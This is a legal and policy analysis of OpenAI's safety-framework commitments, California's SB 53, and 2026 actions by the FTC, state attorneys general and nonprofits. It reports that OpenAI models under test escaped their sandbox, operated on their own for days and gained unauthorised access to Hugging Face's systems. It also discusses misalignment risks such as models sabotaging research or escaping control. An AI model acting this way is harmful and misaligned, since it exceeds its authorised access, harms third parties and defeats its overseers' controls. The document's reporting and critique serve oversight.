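OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman announced GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI was more cautious in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), writing that it had no definitive evidence the model was High but could not rule it out. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three hacking tests. On one, a set of attacks on simulated networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

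For a model at this level, the framework calls for security controls, safeguards against misuse by customers, and safeguards against misalignment. The misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model that deceives its developer or works against the developer's intentions. OpenAI described the security controls and misuse safeguards in the system card, but the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place.

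The disputed clause covers large-scale use inside OpenAI. The worry is that a model skilled at hacking could sabotage research or escape while employees are using it. OpenAI could therefore have broken this promise even if it had never released the model.

The Midas Project published its analysis on Watchtower. Neither Nolan's report nor Gallagher's later account in the group's newsletter mentions a complaint to the attorney general, so it is unclear whether the group filed one. Under SB 53, the public can report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law creates no procedure for outsiders to report that a developer has violated its safety framework. A group can still write to the attorney general, as the petitioners in the OpenAI restructuring did.

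Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would not confirm or deny an investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain still said only that "some have claimed" a violation, and it mentioned no investigation or penalty.

### Two readings of one clause

The framework's entry for High cybersecurity capability has separate columns for the risk and the safeguards. In the safeguards column, OpenAI required protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" with no other condition. In the risk column, it warned that a model able to bypass its controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction.

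In the system card, OpenAI read the two columns together. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that High cybersecurity capability alone triggered the safeguards. It said the "intended meaning" was that the safeguards are needed only when the model also has long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the groups behind the Replika complaint, accused OpenAI of calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan or updated it in time. "It doesn't look ambiguous to me," he wrote. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, saying he had seen no credible argument that OpenAI might have complied. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also concluded that the clause was clear.

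The critics have the better argument about the clause. Other safeguards in the same column carry conditions, such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI knew how to limit a requirement but did not limit this one to autonomous models. The words "in conjunction with" appear in OpenAI's explanation of its concern, not in its list of safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published before the dispute began, also says that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, though the qualifier helps OpenAI a little.

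The rest of the document better supports OpenAI's reading. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk", and the only risk in this entry that clearly involves a misaligned model depends on autonomy. A model that cannot act alone for long may not need safeguards against that risk. The column heading also calls the safeguards "guidelines", although the entries begin with "Require".

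A second table, on abilities that OpenAI was still studying, can be read either way. Its entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. Critics could argue that this covers every such model. But the neighbouring entries set out what OpenAI will do once it finds the ability each describes, which suggests that the report is due only when a model also has long-range autonomy. The stricter reading would also have required reports for the models that OpenAI had treated as High in biology since July 2025, which the Midas Project did not allege.

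Another passage in the framework is harder for OpenAI to explain. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that a safeguards report can make to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. On that reading, OpenAI can use a lack of autonomy to meet the requirement if it provides evidence, but not to skip the requirement.

The clause probably required OpenAI to make a documented case about misalignment before using the model widely inside the company. A strong argument that the model lacked autonomy might have met that requirement.

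### How much OpenAI knew about the model's autonomy

OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks using a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on these tests, and that the company's experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the judgement.

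OpenAI was therefore stricter about hacking than about autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but accepted the lack of evidence for long-range autonomy as sufficient. Mowshowitz argued that a company that cannot rule out a dangerous ability must act as if the model has it, and pointed out that OpenAI had recognised the need for a test ten months earlier. OpenAI could answer that it chose to be cautious about hacking and had never promised the same caution for every ability.

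There was some evidence of autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

But the model also failed in ways that matter for an unsupervised attack. It could not complete two simulated attacks that involved evading defences or hijacking a network's infrastructure. In tests by the security company Irregular, it solved none of a benchmark's multi-stage attack challenges. On some of Irregular's other challenges, it asked for hints or gave up, against its instructions. OpenAI may well have been right that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but the company had no good way to show this.

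If the critics' reading is correct, OpenAI had little other defence. It monitored its employees' use of the model only after the fact. It conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment, because the monitoring could neither prevent harm nor stop a model from subverting other safeguards. OpenAI could still have disputed whether its internal use was "large-scale", but that would have been difficult because it described its monitoring as a "large-scale" system covering all internal use of its Codex coding tools in their standard setup.

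### What OpenAI risked

OpenAI explained its reading publicly on the day it released the model, which is good evidence that it was not trying to hide anything. The good faith exception would probably protect its later statement that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53, but would not protect it from the charge of failing to follow the framework. A court could still impose a smaller penalty because of the company's openness.

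The allegation also assumes that the Preparedness Framework was the document SB 53 required OpenAI to follow in February. Nolan reported the dispute on that basis. In its defence to her, OpenAI disputed the meaning of the clause but did not dispute that the framework was the required document.

OpenAI could have avoided most of this by changing the clause before the release and publishing its reasons. The Midas Project similarly argued that the company should have cleared up any ambiguity first. In the system card, OpenAI promised to clarify its meaning in future versions of the framework. Seven months later it had not updated the framework, according to Not For Private Gain.

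Nolan reported that the penalties could reach millions of dollars. Gallagher compared the maximum of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. Mowshowitz wrote that if the fine were the only concern, he would not delay the model by even a day to avoid it. He thought the main benefit of SB 53 here was that the public can easily understand the statement "OpenAI appears to have broken the law."

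Mowshowitz also thought the law was punishing OpenAI for making good commitments and for admitting that it had not met them.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, which designated OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* as the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remained company policy. If OpenAI now breaks a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it probably does not violate the duty to follow its SB 53 framework.

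The two documents differ on several points:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of hacking ability | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No duty to halt development, but no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Next level down | A list of safeguards, including the disputed ones against misalignment | "Appropriate" safety measures |
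| Models used only inside OpenAI | Includes agents that are a substantial advance in capability | Included "in some cases" |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI "will work with" them if it thinks a release warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |

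Not For Private Gain, whose authors include Calvin, called the new framework "a watered-down version" of the old one. The criticism is strongest on halting development. Both documents describe the highest level of hacking ability in almost the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework requires development to stop at that level.

The coalition's point about outside evaluators is weaker, because OpenAI had always reserved the right to decide when a release needed outside testing. The new framework is also broader in some respects. It covers manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework, and it applies to much smaller disasters.

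OpenAI said it keeps two documents because the Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond the law, may define catastrophic risk differently, and develops along with the company's practices. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) still described the older document as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The reasoning has some merit, because a cautious company would have a reason to promise less if every voluntary promise became enforceable.

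The duty to halt is not an experimental idea, so OpenAI didn't need to keep it out of a legal document. In the new framework's introduction, the company explains why it has two documents but not why it left that duty out of the enforceable one. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework until May, SB 53 required the company to publish a justification for the change. SB 53 sets no standard for that justification, so a general explanation may be enough.

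Anthropic had taken the same step before SB 53 took effect. It kept its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document and published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Gallagher described the framework as "significantly thinner", with risk tiers that carried no binding safeguards. She concluded that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the company had designed the framework to be easy to comply with.

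A voluntary promise can still affect what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing when its unreleased model Astra approached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August without updating the Preparedness Framework to say which safeguards a Critical model needs. Not For Private Gain accused OpenAI of improvising. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards elsewhere, because it had listed measures such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights. Under the May arrangement, the attorney general would have trouble using SB 53 to test that argument.

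Moving a promise to another document does not remove all the legal risk, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, in any document. If OpenAI falsely claimed to have followed the Preparedness Framework, the attorney general could still seek a penalty. Section 5 and California's unfair competition law would also apply.

The February dispute came up again after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. The models had operated independently for days, so OpenAI could hardly deny their long-range autonomy. "Where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI was already treating one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, so even its own reading of the clause would now require misalignment safeguards for large-scale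 internal use. The watchdog had a much stronger factual case than in February but probably a weaker legal one, because the clause was no longer part of the framework OpenAI had designated under SB 53.

### Why OpenAI reportedly did not have to disclose the July incident

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the Hugging Face hack did not qualify. Of the four kinds of incident the law recognises, two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

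The fourth kind, which is closest to what happened, covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It does not cover behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The exclusion probably does not settle whether OpenAI had to report the incident. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and switched off the models' safety filters for it, but did not ask them to escape. One could argue that the test was meant to elicit attacks on its targets, not on OpenAI's own controls. To find the incident reportable, the state would still have had to treat exploiting a software flaw as deception. OpenAI had a reasonable case for not reporting it.

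Requiring OpenAI to report the incident would not necessarily have informed the public, because the state's public records law does not cover these reports. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. A company's duty to report an incident is separate from its duty to follow its framework, so an incident it did not have to report could still be evidence of a violation.

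### The amendments OpenAI backed

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which drew on reporting by Politico, it proposed that developers should have to:

- monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation
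- strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models cannot get around internal controls

OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The definition closely fits the Hugging Face hack, but it might not cover a model that escaped its test environment without attacking anyone else, or one that sabotaged OpenAI's own research.

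Calvin said he welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. But he found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now described itself as a supporter of SB 53, given how it had behaved while the bill was pending.

Others suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the new costs could create a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller ones. OpenAI made a similar argument against state regulation in 2025, warning that early-stage companies often cannot absorb such costs. The objection would be much weaker if the new duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as the duty to follow a framework does. Kimura thought the protections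 might be necessary even if they also helped OpenAI.

The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI could get the changes passed in time.

In February, OpenAI argued that its framework did not require misalignment safeguards for a model it was using internally. In August, it asked the state to require a related safeguard, monitoring during development, of every developer the law covers. A company can change a duty in its own framework and has 30 days to explain why, but it would need the legislature to change a duty in the statute.

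## Federal and state investigations of AI companies in 2026

The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex led to no known enforcement action, but officials became much more active within months. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, 15 state attorneys general threatened to take action against the company in August, and the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Advocacy groups had been asking for such action since 2023, though there is little evidence that their complaints caused it.

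### FTC policy from 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases over deceptive uses of AI. One was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle. Two months later the FTC settled with Evolv, which makes AI security scanners, over its claims about how well the scanners detected weapons in schools.

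Both cases relied on ordinary deception law. They were encouraging for groups that could point to a specific advertising claim, such as those that complained about Replika in January 2025, but less so for EPIC, whose October 2024 complaint challenged OpenAI's general claim to advance "safe and beneficial" AI.

In another of the five cases, the FTC used a more ambitious theory. It alleged that Rytr gave users the means to deceive shoppers by selling a writing tool that could turn a few words into a detailed product review. Rytr settled, and the commissioners approved the case 3–2. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented because he did not think the possibility of fraudulent use was enough to make a tool illegal.

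Ferguson became FTC chairman in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House told the FTC to review every investigation begun under the previous administration, and to seek to change or cancel any order that would "unduly burden AI innovation". The review covered the 2023 investigation of OpenAI, and the FTC does not appear to have said whether it continued that investigation. The instruction did not cover complaints that had never led to an investigation, but it probably discouraged staff from opening cases based on new legal theories.

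The FTC cancelled the Rytr order in December 2025, citing the White House plan. It concluded that the original charges had not shown a violation of Section 5. The decision was a setback for any group whose complaint relied on what users might do with a product, as parts of CAIDP's complaint about GPT-4 did. Character.AI could also try to use it against the complaint about therapy chatbots by arguing that it only supplies a tool for making characters, although its own model writes the characters' replies.

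The Rytr decision did little to weaken complaints about a company's own false statements. In April 2025, the FTC under Ferguson charged Workado with advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent tests had found it to be 53% accurate. But the decision did make consent orders look less durable, since they normally last 20 years and Rytr's lasted about one.

The policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 could affect complaints to the states. It followed a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" of AI models. Most cases in which groups allege broken safety promises should be unaffected, because they concern a company's advertising rather than what its model writes. State attempts to change how a chatbot talks could face more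 difficulty.

None of this suggested that the FTC was about to open a large investigation into AI safety.

### The letter from 15 attorneys general

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

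On 3 August, 15 attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They did not name a statute or identify a statement that had misled anyone.

Consumer protection law does not clearly apply to the incident. The direct victim, Hugging Face, was another company, and it had not relied on an OpenAI advertisement. The attorneys general could argue that running dangerous tests without adequate controls is an unfair practice. They would then have to show that the practice caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, but they wrote mainly about an "imminent risk" to their citizens.

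A deception case would need a public assurance that the incident contradicted, such as a claim that OpenAI tests its models securely. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird came closer to alleging deception in her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), where she accused the company of having "downplayed the severity of this breach". OpenAI's account of the incident could itself be deceptive if it left out something important to its customers. California's attorney general, who did not sign the letter, later sued OpenAI partly over its assurances about safeguards.

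The signatories asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including:

- its public statements and internal reviews of the incident
- earlier cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to a computer system
- its policies for keeping tests safe
- internal concerns or recommendations about stronger safeguards for testing

The last two categories could be especially useful in court because they might show that OpenAI knew its safeguards were weak while it was telling the public something else. Unlike a subpoena, the letter did not oblige OpenAI to hand anything over, but in it the attorneys general warned that a court could punish the company for destroying evidence if the states later sued. They also demanded that OpenAI not retaliate against employees who reported unlawful or harmful activities. This matters because employees are often the only people outside management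 who know whether a company carried out a safety test.

Among other things, the attorneys general demanded that OpenAI "immediately cease and desist" from internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking. They said such tests posed an imminent risk until OpenAI could show it was able to run them "in a controlled and responsible way".

The letter's demand could conflict with what watchdogs want. OpenAI's safety framework depends on measuring how well a model can hack, and a company that stopped measuring could release a dangerous model without knowing it. The demand makes more sense as a call to suspend badly contained tests, and the condition about control supports that reading. The demand had no legal force without a court order. OpenAI's pause in August was probably because of Astra's hacking ability, not the letter.

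### The FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, after the *New York Post* reported the investigation. The confirmation was unusually open for the agency, whose 2023 investigation of OpenAI became public only through a leak.

CBS News reported that the FTC launched the investigation in the summer. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. The incident can't have been the original cause, though it very likely influenced what the FTC asked for later.

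The FTC sent civil investigative demands to both companies on 14 October. Each ran to more than 50 pages, compared with 20 for the demand to OpenAI in 2023. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency wanted documents on:

- security incidents
- safeguards
- marketing
- privacy policies

The request for marketing materials matters because a security failure alone does not prove deception. The FTC could use both sets of documents to compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its staff knew about incidents.

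The FTC also planned to seek information from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). An outside tester may have records of when it received a model and what it found, which could help settle disputes like PauseAI's with Google over when outsiders tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Sworn testimony could help the agency establish who approved a safety claim and what evidence they had for it.

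Neither company responded to Walker's request for comment in September. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. The warning appeared in its filing to sell shares to the public, which became available on the day of the testimony demands. Companies must tell investors about serious risks, so the warning does not mean that Anthropic expects to lose.

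The evidence that the FTC singled out Anthropic is weak. Anthropic told investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the testimony demands appeared to confirm this. But OpenAI had received a document demand of similar length, and the FTC said it wanted to question people besides Anthropic's executives.

Ferguson's views make it hard to predict what the FTC will do. Shortly before the investigation became public, he accused AI companies of frightening Americans so that policymakers would build a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. He has also said that companies should not release AI systems that aren't safe. These positions are compatible, since he can distrust the companies' motives for seeking regulation and still suspect them of misleading customers.

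News of the investigation came one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Walker reported that the accord's rules were similar to what the companies were already doing. If a company breaks the accord, the FTC could treat its signature as a deceptive claim, but the agency would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, as with the Seoul pledges.

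As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have charged either company or announced a settlement, which is unsurprising less than two months after the document demands.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026, in what he called the first lawsuit by a state against the company. The suit's ten counts include negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The count closest to an advocacy group's complaint alleges deception under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Florida must show, as the FTC would under its own standard, that a claim was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

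In its *Complaint* (2026), Florida included a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls, followed immediately by the words "Not so." According to Orlando Weekly, the screenshot contained the phrase "Built with safety in mind". Florida also challenged several other statements, some much easier to test than others.

| OpenAI's statement | Florida's main evidence | Weakness in Florida's case |
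|---|---|---|
| Parental controls are "Built with safety in mind" | Parents get no alerts unless accounts are linked, and then only in limited situations | The phrase describes an aim, not a level of protection |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Researchers posing as teenagers received dangerous advice; the free version does not check ages | "Helps" promises less than "keeps" |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI shortened tests and dissolved safety teams | The claim is too general to test easily |
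| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Chatbots including ChatGPT made frequent errors about news, law and tax | OpenAI could call it obvious exaggeration |

The statement about teenagers is probably Florida's best target. It is an express safety claim addressed to families, and "by default" suggests that parents don't have to do anything. Florida alleged that parents must link their child's account to their own for the controls to work. OpenAI could answer that it applies other protections to teenagers automatically. The court would then need evidence of how those protections worked when OpenAI made the statement.

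Timing could weaken some of Florida's other evidence. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, published its tests with fictional teenagers in August 2025, a month before OpenAI introduced parental controls. The tests show that ChatGPT was giving dangerous advice then, but they don't show that a claim about later safeguards was false. Florida would have a stronger case if it repeated the tests on the current product.

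### The evidence on safety testing

Florida also alleged that OpenAI falsely claimed that ChatGPT "goes through adequate safety testing". Its evidence concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. According to Florida, OpenAI moved up the launch to beat Google by a day and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman allegedly overruled them.

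One employee told reporters that colleagues planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI's preparedness team, which evaluates severe risks, later admitted that the process had been "squeezed". Florida took most of this from news reports, so the state would still need documents or witnesses to prove its claims at trial.

Florida would also have to identify the promise that OpenAI broke. It does not appear to have quoted a statement in which the company told customers how thoroughly it had tested GPT-4o. One article it cited has a headline about OpenAI breaking a "Promise to Rigorously Test AI for Danger", but Florida did not quote that promise. Instead it referred briefly to the Preparedness Framework, which it said required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems. OpenAI could reply that GPT-4o was not high-risk under the framework, or that consumers never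 read it.

OpenAI had also made a more precise promise, to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. Florida alleged that the team received only 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest equipment, a figure that could be checked against company records. But Florida put this allegation in a long account of Altman's management and did not list the promise among the statements it called deceptive. That may have been sensible, since few people probably chose ChatGPT because of how much computing power OpenAI gave a research team.

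Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation and, unlike the FTC, can do so for a first violation. A violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so Florida does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. It is also seeking damages and a permanent ban on misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks.

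### OpenAI's response and the request for an injunction

OpenAI first moved the suit to federal court, arguing that Florida's references to a federal children's privacy law raised a federal question. Florida replied that it was suing only under state law, and on 10 July asked Judge Aileen Cannon to return the case to state court, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

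On 10 September, Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) that the federal court had agreed it lacked jurisdiction. The dispute took up most of the summer, and the ruling did not address whether OpenAI had deceived anyone.

OpenAI has given a fuller defence in three private lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University by a gunman who had used ChatGPT. It argued that it is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a "product" under liability law (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). These arguments could help against Florida's defective-design claims but would not help against its deception claim, because a company can mislead customers about a service as well as a product.

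On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reported that he wanted the court to:

- stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails
- bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT
- stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
- restrict its human-like language and its attempts to prolong conversations

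The third request follows naturally from a deception case. The first goes much further, because a company can stop making a false safety claim without stopping its research. Florida would probably have to rely on its public nuisance claim to win that request. The request about human-like language is the most likely to conflict with the FTC's proposed policy on state rules for AI outputs, although Florida argues that such language is itself misleading.

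Florida's lawyers wrote that OpenAI and Altman had "publicly endorsed" an injunction by asking the government to restrain them. This argument was clever but not very convincing, because an executive can favour a general slowdown without agreeing to stop while competitors continue. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the company wanted policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

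As evidence, Florida cited the Hugging Face incident, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Those incidents varied in severity, however, and most of the ones examined so far were not known to have caused harm.

As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled on the injunction or on whether any of OpenAI's statements were deceptive. Other states have made similar claims. On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users about ChatGPT's safety.

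### What prompted the officials to act

Florida gave the clearest indication of what had prompted its case. The Florida Attorney General's office said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation the month before, after reading the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. In its complaint, the state drew heavily on press investigations and lawsuits by victims' families, and did not mention a request for investigation from an advocacy group.

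Nonprofits still contributed evidence to the case, without having to persuade Florida to adopt their legal theory. Florida cited tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and surveys by Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for children. When the state asked for the injunction, it repeated the Center's remark that ChatGPT had "no guardrails."

The 15 attorneys general wrote 13 days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, relying on news reports and Hugging Face's technical account. They credited no advocacy group and did not cite the Midas Project's February allegation. None of them could enforce SB 53, a California law, because California was not among the 15 states.

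The cause of the FTC's investigation is harder to identify. CAIDP and EPIC had both asked the agency to investigate OpenAI, and their complaints may still have been on file. But by the summer of 2026, CAIDP's complaint was more than three years old and EPIC's was more than a year and a half old, and neither was about Anthropic. The FTC has not publicly credited either group, and Florida's lawsuit or the agency's own study of companion chatbots could equally have drawn its attention to the subject.

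The complaints may have had a slower effect that is difficult to measure. In 2023, CAIDP argued that consumer protection law applied to ChatGPT's confident errors and its risks to children, and Florida made similar arguments three years later. But officials could easily have reached the same view on their own after the intervening deaths and lawsuits.

### The nonprofits go to court

Some groups sued AI companies rather than wait for regulators to act. On 29 September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, accusing the company of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice", Walker reported. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a broader suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models, according to Claims Journal.

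The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. CAIDP had used OpenAI's admissions in a similar way, but conceded that existential risk was outside the FTC's authority. Public Citizen and its allies have made that risk central to their case. The warnings make a deception claim difficult, because a company that says its technology could be catastrophic has disclosed the danger. The warnings better support the argument that imposing the danger on everyone else is unfair.

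Unlike a complaint to a regulator, a lawsuit requires a judge to rule on the nonprofits' claims, and the nonprofits can appeal if they lose. If the case survives the companies' initial motions to dismiss, the nonprofits can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. If they win, the court can issue an order binding the companies, and the nonprofits can themselves ask the court to enforce it. EPIC did not have that option when it believed Google had broken its agreement with the FTC.

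But the nonprofits face obstacles that a regulator would not. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. Public Citizen did not buy a defective chatbot, so it may have to argue that it diverted staff and other resources to counter the practice. The California Supreme Court accepted that kind of argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but the resources must have gone toward responding to the practice, not just suing over it. Private plaintiffs also cannot collect damages or the civil penalties available to the attorney general.

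The nonprofits' request to halt frontier AI may be the largest obstacle to their case. California courts can decline to decide an unfair competition case if it would require them to set complicated economic policy, and a judge could well think that legislators should make this decision. The nonprofits could reply that legislators have not acted and that a court often has to stop a dangerous activity before it causes harm. A narrower order, such as one requiring stronger containment during tests, would be easier for a judge to grant and supervise.
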